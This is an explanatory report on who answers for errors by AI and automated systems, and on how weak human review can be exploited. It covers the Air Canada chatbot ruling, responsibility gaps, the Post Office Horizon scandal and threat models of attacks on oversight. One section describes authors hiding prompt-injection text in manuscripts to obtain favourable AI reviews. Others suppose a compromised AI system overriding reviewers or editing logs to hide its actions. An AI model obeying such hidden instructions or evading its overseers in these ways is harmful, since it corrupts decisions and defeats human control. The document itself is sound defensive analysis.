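# Security risks when nobody answers for AI errors and human oversight is weak

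## What it means when nobody answers for an AI error

Organisations use software, including AI systems, to make or recommend decisions that employees once made alone, such as whether to refund a ticket or approve a payment. An automated output is any decision, recommendation, text or action that such software produces. When an automated output is wrong, somebody usually has to explain the error, pay for the harm or repair the system. If nobody does, the error is a security problem as well as an injustice, because people inside and outside the organisation can learn to profit from it.

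A Canadian dispute over an air fare depended on whether a company could deny responsibility for its software. On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could still get the lower fare by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. However, the reply linked to a page stating that the airline accepted no claims after travel. Moffatt booked flights, applied for the reduction within a week and got no refund. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words" and wrote that the company had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot.

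Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and he called that "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the website and that the company was responsible for everything on the website. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers replied that a customer had no way of knowing which part of the site to trust and should not have to check one part against another. The airline also relied on contract terms that it never produced. Rivers found negligent misrepresentation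 because the company had not taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on them and lost money. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

The ruling is a modest precedent. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision. Hedley (2024), in a legal mailing list post titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Barry Sookman, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), saw it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Air Canada also filed very little evidence, so the outcome is a poor guide to how a better-prepared defence would fare.

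### Paying, explaining and taking the blame

Rivers settled who had to pay. He did not find out why the chatbot gave the wrong rule, and he did not need to.

Liability is the legal duty to pay for or repair harm, and statutes differ between countries on who bears it. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) uses a similar definition from Mark Bovens, in which an actor must justify their conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgement. The tribunal was such a forum, but Air Canada gave it no information about the nature of the chatbot, and the decision does not explain how the error arose. Blame is a judgement that a person did wrong and has no good excuse. Rivers found that the company had been careless but named no employee who should have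 taken more care.

An organization can therefore pay compensation for an error while its cause stays unknown. The owner of an automated decision is the named person who must explain it and has the power to change or stop the system. Air Canada may have had such a person, but if so, Moffatt never learned who it was.

### Why an owner can be missing

Sometimes nobody answers for an error because of how the technology works. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias starts from the principle that people can fairly answer only for what they know about and control. With an ordinary machine, the operator answers for the results while it runs to its specification, and the manufacturer answers for any flaw. Matthias then imagines an office lift that learns from traffic in the building and adjusts its own program. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the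 missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted that behaviour, because the lift had changed its parameters since installation, and nobody else controlled it either. This is a responsibility gap, a situation in which an automated system causes harm and no person can fairly or practically answer for it.

Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still answer for selling such lifts without proper warnings. This is a large concession because it means people could answer for the decision to sell a system even when nobody answers for a particular wrong output. The tribunal in Moffatt's case reasoned in a similar way when it asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care, without asking whether anyone could have foreseen that one reply.

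Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Matthias described only one gap of four:

- A culpability gap opens when nobody deserves blame, as after an avoidable crash of an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented.
- A moral accountability gap opens when people cannot explain their own decisions to each other. Their example is a doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that came from an AI system.
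- A public accountability gap opens when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. Some US states hired private contractors to build systems for allocating welfare benefits, and the contractors could not or would not disclose why those systems made mistakes.
- An active responsibility gap concerns the time before any harm. A manager at a software company may sincerely believe that limiting a product's ill effects is somebody else's job.

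Only some of this depends on machine learning, since a bureaucracy with simple software can produce the same gaps. There is also a reasonable argument that the culpability gap needs no special remedy. Simpson and Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, observe that bridges sometimes collapse even though everybody took reasonable precautions, and that society accepts this. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, while what it means for AI is disputed. Their reply seems right, but it implies that the gap results from missing standards, which people can write.

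In other cases, many people each had a little control. Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, an article on government. Because many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. Thompson (2017) returns to the problem in *Designing Responsibility*, using the Gulf oil spill as one example. Perhaps no individual caused the environmental damage, but a search for those who failed to take the usual safety precautions in drilling the well is more likely to identify individuals. Thompson also rejects the common excuse, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If it excused one person, it would also excuse every possible replacement, leaving nobody responsible for something that people plainly did. He accepts that some responsibility still can't be assigned to individuals,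 since the harm from a large failure can exceed anything its individual contributors did.

When responsibility for an automated system's error is unclear, the blame sometimes falls on a human operator who had little control over the system. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Her examples include the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Early on, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber would likely not be at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver. Investigators later found that Uber had deactivated the Volvo's automatic emergency braking and relied on the driver instead, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). In 17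 of 20 simulation tests by Volvo, the car avoided the crash.

However, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber* quotes the agency's chairman, who called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of company decisions. The case therefore supports a narrower reading of Elish, in which blame can fall on an operator who deserves some of it and still draw attention away from the people who switched off the brakes.

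### The people who check

Many organisations respond to the concern that nobody is responsible for an AI system's errors by having a person monitor the system or check its outputs. Human oversight is the general power of people to monitor an AI system, intervene in it and stop it. Human review is narrower and means that a person checks a particular output before or after it takes effect.

In a hypothetical payments office, an AI system recommends "pay" or "hold" for each of 1,000 requests a day, and ten of its recommendations are wrong. Five people review the recommendations. If they split the work evenly, each reviews 200 a day, of which two on average are wrong. A reviewer who approved every recommendation without reading it would therefore be right 99% of the time.

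Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output with less checking than it needs. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out that this bias is especially likely when a system works well, because people then have good reason to turn their attention to other tasks. If nothing bad happens for a while, they may develop what psychologists call learned carelessness.

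Approval fatigue, the loss of attention that follows repeated requests for approval, has a different source. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes it among users of AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out several steps, such as sending messages or changing files. The agent keeps asking for permission to continue, and the user stops looking closely at what they are permitting. A reviewer in the payments office could thoroughly distrust the system and still be too tired to read the 180th request. According to Sterz and colleagues, research on whether people catch automated errors is mixed.

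Sterz and colleagues treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and derive four conditions for an effective reviewer from it. First, the reviewer needs to know enough about the situation, which in the payments office means seeing the request and its supporting documents as well as the word "pay". Second, they need the power to intervene. Sterz and colleagues call a "hold" button that the payment software ignores a pseudo-option. Third, they need control over their own actions, including their attention. Exhaustion or a very dull job can take away that control. Fourth, they need fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk. A reviewer whose bonus depends on speed has a reason to put speed first.

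On this account, a person who has the knowledge, power and self-control is morally responsible for the job, and one who also has fitting intentions is effective at it. The conditions also help identify crumple zones. A reviewer who sees only the recommendation, or cannot really stop a payment, lacks the knowledge or power to be responsible, so it is unfair to blame them for the two errors that went past, whatever their job description says. Intentions are the hardest of the four conditions to build into a system. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the same conditions to interface design and accepts that designers may be unable to stop a person with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, though a more satisfying job could make good intentions more likely. The conditions are a conceptual proposal, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words like "sufficient"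 vague and do not say how much knowledge or power is enough for a given office.

### From an unowned error to somebody's gain

These ideas together imply that when nobody answers for an error, the organisation has less reason to prevent it and reviewers have less reason to look for it. Nobody has the job of tracing it afterwards, so it recurs, and whoever gains from it keeps gaining. In the payments office, a wrong "pay" can enrich the person who sent the request, whereas a wrong "hold" leaves the money with the office.

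Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the more people can legitimately avoid blame, the less incentive they have to prevent wrongdoing. They base this on reasoning about incentives, not measurement, and other incentives exist. A wrong "pay" costs the office its own money. A customer's complaint led Air Canada's representative to note the chatbot's fault a year before the tribunal ordered anything. And if an output really is as unpredictable as that of Matthias's lift, an owner with every incentive to prevent it may still fail.

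Sterz and colleagues expect reviewers who feel accountable to pay closer attention, but they also describe how accountability can discourage them from overriding the AI. A reviewer who must file a report after every override, and who fears having no good explanation to put in it, may let a recommendation stand. Approval becomes the safe choice for reviewers when an office requires reasons for overrides but not for approvals.

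*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) considers fleets of machines controlled by AI systems. After an accident, the machine vendor, the algorithm provider and the factory operator each have reason to blame the others, and debugging logs do not establish who wrote an entry or whether any are missing. Du and Chen are proposing their own auditing system, so they have some interest in making the current situation look hopeless. Their account also complicates the claim that errors are harder to trace when nobody answers for them, since the parties fight over the records because they might be held liable. Investigators can also trace a failure without blaming anyone. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 declined to assign individual blame, yet its 567-page report gave a detailed account of events and recommended reforms. Thompson thinks that refusal had serious drawbacks, because an analysis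 that leaves out individual responsibility is an inadequate guide for later decision makers.

Whether someone can gain from a lasting error depends on the kind of error. If the ten wrong recommendations fall at random, a claimant who is wrongly paid has been lucky and has learned nothing that would help with the next request. Someone can exploit the errors deliberately if they can tell which requests the system will get wrong, or can write a request so that it does. The office itself can profit from wrong "holds" without predicting any of them, provided that enough of the people affected give up before anyone has to explain the decision.

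## How outsiders can exploit unowned outputs and weak review

In the hypothetical payments office, a claimant who sends a false invoice profits if the AI system recommends "pay" and a reviewer agrees. An outsider can also report a rival supplier as a fraud so that the office holds the rival's money. Afterwards the outsider may deny having sent anything, which is called repudiation in security when no record can prove who took the action.

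When nobody owns the output, the false invoice goes untraced, the rival supplier has nobody to appeal to, and nobody is responsible for keeping a record that would disprove the denial.

### Getting a false output accepted

Some researchers who peer-review manuscripts for journals and conferences now hand them to a large language model, an AI system that reads and writes text. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that authors had put instructions in their manuscripts that were invisible to human readers but readable by a language model. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for more and found 18 such manuscripts on arXiv, a public archive where researchers often post papers before peer review. In ten, the authors simply asked for a favourable review, and in three they supplied a detailed outline of one. Security researchers call this indirect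 prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI system will process. It works because the system cannot reliably tell a document's content from an instruction.

The hidden text is documented, but people dispute why authors added it. One author planned to withdraw a manuscript. Another defended the practice as a way to catch reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin doubts this defence because a harmless instruction with a visible effect on the review would have been enough to catch them, yet these instructions all favoured the author. Many were also nearly identical, which suggests authors copied them from one another, perhaps without much thought.

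Lin does not show that the hidden text won an acceptance for any of the 18 papers. In Lin's own trial, the hidden text made no difference when the user had explicitly asked the model for critical comments, but other researchers whom Lin cites raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99 with injected text. The count of 18 is a minimum, since authors could remove the text before posting a paper publicly.

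The attack works only if a reviewer lets a model do the judging, and journals and conferences had different rules about that. Lin cites a survey in which 46% of the top 100 medical journals banned AI in peer review, 32% allowed it under conditions and 22% gave no guidance. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned its reviewers from using language models in 2025, but still declared that an author who hid a request for a favourable review had committed misconduct. In its statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, ICML compares such an author to someone who offers a bribe to a reviewer who is not supposed to take one.

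*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML's organisers rejected 497 papers in 2026, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 reviewers with papers of their own at the conference had broken the rules on AI use. The organisers had put hidden text of their own into every submitted paper, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences’ use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*. So people whose job is to trace careless review can do it on a large scale and impose a penalty that reviewers will notice. NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, ran a similar check. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, objected that reviewers get too much blame because they are "the visible point of failure". Her complaint resembles Elish's about moral crumple zones, although a reviewer who chose to break a rule had more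 control than most of the people Elish had in mind.

### Turning a system against somebody else

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law, lets copyright owners ask online services to take down infringing material. Google has processed more than 9 billion such requests, most of them legitimate, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA Takedowns*. People cannot have investigated each one closely, so the process presumably relies on trusting most senders' claims.

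In November 2023, Google sued Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien in a federal court in California. Google (2023) alleged that the two men had created at least 65 accounts and used them to send thousands of fraudulent notices against more than 117,000 web addresses. The men appeared to be connected with websites that sold printed T-shirts, and Google alleged that they wanted to remove rival sellers from its search results. The rivals bore the loss, although they took no part in the exchange between the men and Google.

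These allegations were never tested at trial, because the defendants did not respond. On 27 September 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted a default judgment, in which a court generally accepts the plaintiff's account of the facts. The judge ordered the men to stop, as reported in Techdirt's *Vietnamese Duo Hit With Injunction After 117,000 Bogus DMCA Claims* (2024). The account of the harm comes from Google, which wrote in *Taking legal action to protect users of AI and small businesses* that the notices had removed the websites of over 100,000 businesses and cost them millions of dollars. The complaint's figure is for web addresses, though, and one business can have several.

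### Attacks on human oversight

An attacker can also target the people who are supposed to catch false outputs. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) describe how in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*. Five of them work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. The paper uses threat modelling, a standard method in which security staff describe a system, look at it as an attacker would, choose countermeasures and check for important gaps. Ditz and colleagues did not attack a real system, and they call their analysis theoretical and their lists incomplete.

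The analysis begins with a diagram of who sends what to whom. Users send inputs to the AI system and receive outputs. The overseers receive operating data from the system and can intervene, such as by sending a correction or a shutdown command. They use separate software to help interpret the data. They also report to their superiors and take instructions from them, follow guidelines from an external advisory board, and receive complaints directly from users. Five of the six links in the diagram involve the overseers, so an attacker who controls an overseer can affect almost everything else.

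The diagram also has five privilege boundaries, where information passes between parties with different rights. In the payments office, one boundary is between a claimant, who can only submit a request, and a reviewer, who can stop a payment.

Ditz and colleagues list nine assets that an organisation must protect. They call two of them physical, the overseers' login details and any personal data about users, and the other seven abstract. Three of the abstract assets come from ordinary computer security: keeping information confidential, keeping data and software correct, and keeping the system available. The other four are the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed: knowledge, power to intervene, self-control and fitting intentions. Because these conditions are on the list, bribing a reviewer counts as a security attack, just as stealing the reviewer's password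 does.

To find threats to these assets they use STRIDE, a checklist whose name comes from the initials of six categories.

| STRIDE category | What the attacker does | Example in human oversight | Protective measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Acts under a false identity | Someone with a reviewer's stolen login acts in the reviewer's name | Staff training, encryption, intrusion detection |
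| Tampering | Changes data or the system's behaviour | Corrupted training data leaves reviewers with a false picture of how the AI system works | Transparency, red teaming |
| Repudiation | Performs forbidden operations that nobody can trace | A bribed reviewer hides what they did | Red teaming, transparency, staff training |
| Information disclosure | Reads data without permission | An eavesdropper reads what passes between the AI system and the reviewers | Encryption |
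| Denial of service | Makes a system unavailable | Reviewers lose the connection they need to stop the AI system | Network management, intrusion detection |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains rights they should not have | A compromised AI system overrides the reviewers' interventions | Red teaming, transparency |

Most of the six protective measures are routine in computer security. Intrusion detection means monitoring computers and networks for signs of a break-in. Encryption protects data from eavesdroppers, and network management filters out floods of hostile traffic. Transparency here means keeping information on a system's components, training data and development, so that staff are more likely to notice tampering. In red teaming, an independent group simulates real attackers to find weaknesses. Staff training, the measure most specific to oversight, covers impersonation, threats and bribery.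 Alongside the training, Ditz and colleagues want clear rules on conflicts of interest and a safe channel for reporting pressure.

They describe these measures as a minimal set and do not rank the threats. A practitioner still has to estimate how easy each attack would be and how much damage it could do.

In one worked example, an AI system at an eye clinic suggests diagnoses from retinal scans. The doctors both use and oversee the system, which creates a conflict of interest. A doctor may neglect oversight if doing it properly would reveal their own medical error. The example involves no attacker, but outsiders still benefit because an error the reviewer would rather not find is likely to stay hidden.

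Ditz and colleagues offer less on reviewers who have the right login and a working stop button but still approve a harmful action. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community that publishes free security guidance, covers this problem in its Top 10 for agentic applications (software built on AI agents). OWASP (2025) published the list on 9 December 2025 with help from more than 100 contributors. Its ninth entry is human-agent trust exploitation, which Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* defines as abusing a user's trust and deference to authority to get unsafe approvals or extract sensitive information. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario write in the launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, that confident, polished explanations have misled operators into approving harmful actions.

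The evidence for this entry is thinner than for most of the others. Sotiropoulos and his co-authors insist that none of the ten risks is theoretical, but they name an incident for only six, and trust exploitation is not one of them. Microsoft's remedies are features of its own products. For trust exploitation, it offers controls that prevent data leaks and detect risky interactions, which address information extraction more directly than unsafe approvals.

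OWASP's longer catalogue of threats, *Agentic AI* (2025), includes attacks that overwhelm human reviewers by exploiting their limited attention. The denial-of-service attacks that Ditz and colleagues discuss target networks and software, so an organisation that used only their model could overlook attacks on reviewers.

### Denying an action afterwards

Ditz and colleagues use "repudiation" broadly, for forbidden operations that exploit poor tracking. Partly because the definition is so broad, their summary lists repudiation as a threat to eight of the nine assets, all except availability. Their clinic example is physical interference with a computer in a consulting room, which they also describe as tampering. In the main analysis, the recurring danger involves the log file. An overseer who is bribed or threatened and can edit the log can hide what they did, and an AI system with access to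 the log might do the same. Yet the measures they list against repudiation do not include a protected log.

OWASP's catalogue has an entry on repudiation and untraceability, which covers actions by AI agents that nobody can trace or account for because logging is insufficient or the decision process is opaque. In the first of its three scenarios, an attacker manipulates a financial system's records so that unauthorised transactions are missing or incomplete. In the second, an attacker triggers actions by a security agent that leave little trace for investigators. In the third, which involves no attacker, a company in a regulated industry keeps such poor logs that nobody can check whether its AI system followed the rules. OWASP recommends detailed logs with cryptographic signatures, so that later changes can be detected.

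Untraceable action has no entry of its own in the December 2025 Top 10, but a draft OWASP scoring system lists it as "Agent Untraceability" among its ten core risks. A security team that works only from the Top 10 might therefore give it too little attention.

Even a complete log can fail to reveal an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe a fictional organisation that lets an AI agent handle purchasing. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's broad access rights, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The log entries look legitimate because the attacker acts under the agent's trusted identity. They correctly record that the agent approved the payment, but not who was behind it.

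In another scenario from the same agencies, several agents share the work of approving a payment and the result is wrong. Each agent has a narrow task and the logs are fragmented, so investigators struggle to establish which component or design choice caused the error. An outsider who deliberately caused the error could pass it off as an ordinary fault.

### What an attacker can expect to gain

A simple calculation shows how review and tracing work together. Suppose that a false claim on the payments office is worth 2,000 to the person who sends it, and that being caught and traced costs that person 15,000. These figures and the percentages below are invented. If *a* is the chance that the office accepts the claim and *t* is the chance that it traces a refused claim to the sender, the attacker's expected result per claim is

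*a* × 2,000 − (1 − *a*) × *t* × 15,000.

In a careful office, *a* is 40% and *t* is 50%. The attacker expects to gain 800 from acceptance and lose 4,500 from being traced, a net loss of 3,700 per claim. In a neglected office, *a* is 86% and *t* is 5%, so the attacker expects to gain 1,720 and lose 105, a net profit of 1,615 per claim.

| | Office traces 50% of refused claims | Office traces 5% of refused claims |
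|---|---|---|
| Office accepts 40% of false claims | −3,700 | +350 |
| Office accepts 86% of false claims | +670 | +1,615 |

In this example, either weakness alone is enough to make fraud profitable. With acceptance at 40%, the attack becomes profitable once the office traces fewer than about 9% of refused claims. With acceptance at 86%, the office would have to trace about 82% of refused claims to make the attack unprofitable, because it refuses so few.

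The neglected office would do better to look at claims it has already paid. Suppose it also traced some accepted claims, and each trace cost the attacker the same 15,000 but let them keep the 2,000. Tracing about one accepted claim in eight would wipe out the profit. But somebody would need the job of reviewing payments that nobody has complained about.

The model leaves out the time and money needed to prepare a false claim, and it assumes attackers know the percentages, which they can only guess. It also treats each claim separately, although most attackers would send many. In the neglected office, the chance of being traced is 0.7% per claim, rising to about 50% over 100 claims. In the careful office, it is 30% for a single claim. The model also omits honest claimants, although stricter review would probably delay or refuse some of them.

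The 15,000 is the least realistic figure, since it depends on somebody being able to impose that cost. TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers* reports that Google traced the false copyright notices to two named men, but they ignored the lawsuit, and Google asked for no money. An attacker abroad who can ignore a court order may lose little more than some accounts if traced. If the cost falls to 1,000, the attacker can make an expected profit of 500 per claim even from the careful office. The office has to protect itself from such attackers by refusing their false claims.

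### Whether ordinary security flaws explain more

A security engineer could object that most successful attacks result from ordinary causes, such as a stolen password, excessive access rights or unsafe software, rather than from missing responsibility. This is a strong objection. Ditz and colleagues note that AI systems are still IT systems and remain open to traditional attacks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. Most entries in OWASP's Top 10 also concern technical weaknesses, including compromised components and badly protected messages between agents. The attack that hid text in manuscripts depended on a technical weakness too, and it would have failed against a language model that reliably ignored instructions inside documents, whoever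 was responsible for the review.

The objection is weaker for the copyright notices. Google alleged that the two men had opened accounts and made false statements through a process open to the public, not that they had broken into anything. Flawless software would still have received those notices, and whether a false one succeeded depended on whether anybody checked it and could hold the sender accountable.

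Technical flaws also last longer when nobody has to look for them. In the fictional purchasing case, the organisation gave the agent broad access to reduce friction and evaluated its permissions only at first deployment. Excessive access is an ordinary security flaw, but an owner accountable for the agent's payments would have had a reason to review that access later. The agencies seem to agree, because alongside technical controls they recommend defining who owns the risk and clearly assigning responsibility for errors.

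It is still unknown how much difference a named owner makes. Measuring it would require comparing similar organisations with and without named owners, but Ditz and colleagues and the agencies offer only reasoning and invented scenarios. An owner clearly cannot replace technical security, though. If the purchasing organisation had named someone to answer for every payment but left the agent's access unchanged, the attacker could still have approved the payments.

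## How institutions can use automated outputs to avoid blame

The hypothetical payments office, unlike an outside attacker, gains from every wrong "hold" without doing anything. It avoids blame most easily if its staff treat each recommendation as correct until somebody disproves it. A supplier whose invoice is on hold then has to show that the system made a mistake. To do that, the supplier needs to know what data the system used, why it recommended "hold" and whether other suppliers had the same trouble, but the office has all of those records. The file also contains a reviewer's signature, so the office can answer a complaint about a computer deciding the case by saying that a person did, while the reviewer, if blamed, can point to the system's recommendation.

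Suppose the invoice is worth 400 and gathering evidence for a challenge costs 250 (both figures are invented). A challenge is worth making only if the chance of success is above 250/400, or 62.5%. If the office presumes that the system is right, the supplier is less likely to succeed. If it also withholds the records, success becomes even less likely and the evidence costs more to gather. A supplier who is plainly in the right may therefore sensibly give up, even if nobody in the office planned it.

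The signature also has legal value, because some rules on automated decisions apply only when no person took part. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites Ruschemeier and Hondrich's argument that this distinction is too simple, since automation bias can distort a decision that a person formally makes. Spatola, a social psychologist, warns that human review can become "procedural theater". His article is an opinion piece, but it draws on his own experiments, in which systems that gave direct answers were associated with growing reliance, and people then missed even obvious errors. A reviewer who signs in those conditions protects the organisation and may later become its "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for the system's errors.

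### Horizon and the missing money

Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to Britain's state-owned Post Office, followed fixed rules rather than using AI, and engineers could trace its faults. It is still relevant to AI because the Post Office's way of avoiding blame did not depend on how the software worked. Prosecutors presented its output as fact, and defendants lacked the records to dispute it. An AI system's output could be harder to dispute because even the developers may be unable to explain it.

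Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, entered their sales and cash into Horizon. If a branch had less cash than Horizon's figure, the Post Office generally expected the subpostmaster to pay the difference. In the High Court's *Horizon Issues* judgment (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that faults in the software had caused false shortfalls. In one fault, named after the Scottish branch of Dalmellington, the screen froze while a subpostmaster was recording a delivery of £8,000, and each further press of Enter recorded the delivery again. Horizon recorded four deliveries instead of one, so £24,000 seemed to be missing.

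Fraser also found that Fujitsu employees could insert, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. The Post Office had denied for years that this was possible. For most of the period, the logs of this access recorded at best when an engineer logged on and off, not what the engineer changed. Fujitsu kept fuller data on branch transactions, but subpostmasters depended on the Post Office to request it.

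Horizon had no option for disputing a figure at the end of an accounting period, and a branch could not start the next period until its accounts balanced. Some subpostmasters signed off figures they believed were wrong to keep their branches open, and the Post Office then prosecuted them for false accounting.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) writes that courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon. Rowe, in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*, reports more than 700 convictions and around 1,000 wrongful prosecutions. The lower figure usually refers to cases that the Post Office brought itself, and the higher figures include cases brought by other prosecutors. Some of those convicted went to prison.

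The number of convictions was itself a warning. Mayer Brown counts 90 in the previous 11 years, most of them after Horizon first came into use in 1996. The rate rose from about eight a year to more than 50. Subpostmasters might have become much more dishonest, or the Post Office might have prosecuted more readily because it now had figures to rely on. Another obvious possibility was that the figures were wrong, but the Post Office, which was best placed to investigate this, was receiving the money.

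Freeths' *Governance Lessons From The Post Office Horizon Failure* (2026) describes the Post Office as gaining millions of pounds from subpostmasters who repaid supposed shortfalls. It "just noted the profit" and did not ask why the numbers failed to add up. Freeths is not a neutral source, because it represented the 555 people who sued the Post Office in the High Court. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the Post Office spent more than £100 million of taxpayers' money trying to prevent subpostmasters from proving that Horizon was at fault. The shortfalls were therefore profitable only while individual subpostmasters had to argue alone.

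### The presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 previously required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had been working properly at all relevant times and that any faults had not affected the output. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews the law for the government. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, set out this history in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) and argued that the presumption in effect reversed the burden of proof in some cases.

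People disagree about how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. Probable Futures, an academic research project, told the Ministry that subpostmasters had been unable to rebut it and that the burden should move to prosecutors and software developers. In a press release, the UK Government blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and said that no change to the presumption could stop a party from misleading a court. Both explanations can be true, because a defendant can overcome the presumption with evidence of a computer error, but in these cases the prosecutor controlled that evidence. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal blamed failures of investigation and disclosure, and also found that the Post Office had effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof by insisting that Horizon was reliable.

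Restoring section 69 might also achieve less than its supporters hope. Prosecutors could often satisfy it with a signed certificate from somebody responsible for the computer. Fujitsu and the Post Office were prepared to vouch for Horizon, so requiring a certificate would probably not have saved many defendants. A duty to disclose known faults and access logs would have helped them more.

Campaigners have nonetheless tried several times to change the law. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* describes an attempt in late 2024 to change it through a data bill. The Ministry asked for evidence in January 2025. It wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI and algorithms, but not evidence that a device merely records, according to the Expert Witness Institute. The reform would presumably cover an AI system's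 fraud score but not ordinary camera footage. The Ministry also worried that making prosecutors prove every device worked could slow cases down, as the Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* notes.

In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69 through the Victims and Courts Bill. The legal charity JUSTICE supported her in its briefing *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), which said that the coming use of AI and deepfakes made the change more important. She withdrew the amendment after the debate, hoping the government would offer something later. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* quotes a minister, Lord Stockwood, as saying that work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion". When the bill returned to the Lords on 10 March, peers discussed changes to the rules of criminal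 procedure instead. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, complained that this left in place "the absurdity" of presuming that computer evidence is reliable.

### Who has answered for Horizon

Parliament quashed most of the convictions through an Act that became law on 24 May 2024. By 30 September 2026, the redress schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 people, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Most of that money came from taxpayers. When LBC published *Fujitsu allowed to bid for Government contracts despite Horizon fallout* in 2026, Fujitsu was discussing a contribution with the government but had not yet paid compensation directly to subpostmasters. The Post Office was still using versions of Horizon and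 had extended the contract to March 2027.

Finding out who was responsible has taken longer. In July 2025, the chairman of the public inquiry, Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of his report, which covers the victims' suffering and compensation. The other five volumes deal with what happened and why. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026), he wrote on 8 July that they were still "some months away" and that he would publish them together. He must first warn everyone he intends to criticise and consider their replies. The final report is expected early in 2027, according to a BBC report relayed in UA.News' *UK police focus on 15 suspects in Horizon case*.

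Rowe reported in late 2026 that the police were concentrating on 15 suspects out of more than 50 people of interest and had interviewed 12 of them under caution. They were still preparing files for prosecutors to decide on charges. Their commander had said he needed 210 investigators to finish the files by late 2027 or early 2028, and he had 135.

An inquiry can also lack the power to make people explain themselves. The Post Office's former general counsel, who lives in Australia, declined to give oral evidence, and Williams had no adequate means of compelling her. Computer Weekly reports that the solicitors' regulator has referred her for disciplinary proceedings, alleging that she failed to co-operate with the inquiry by declining. The referral is not a finding about Horizon.

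### Robodebt

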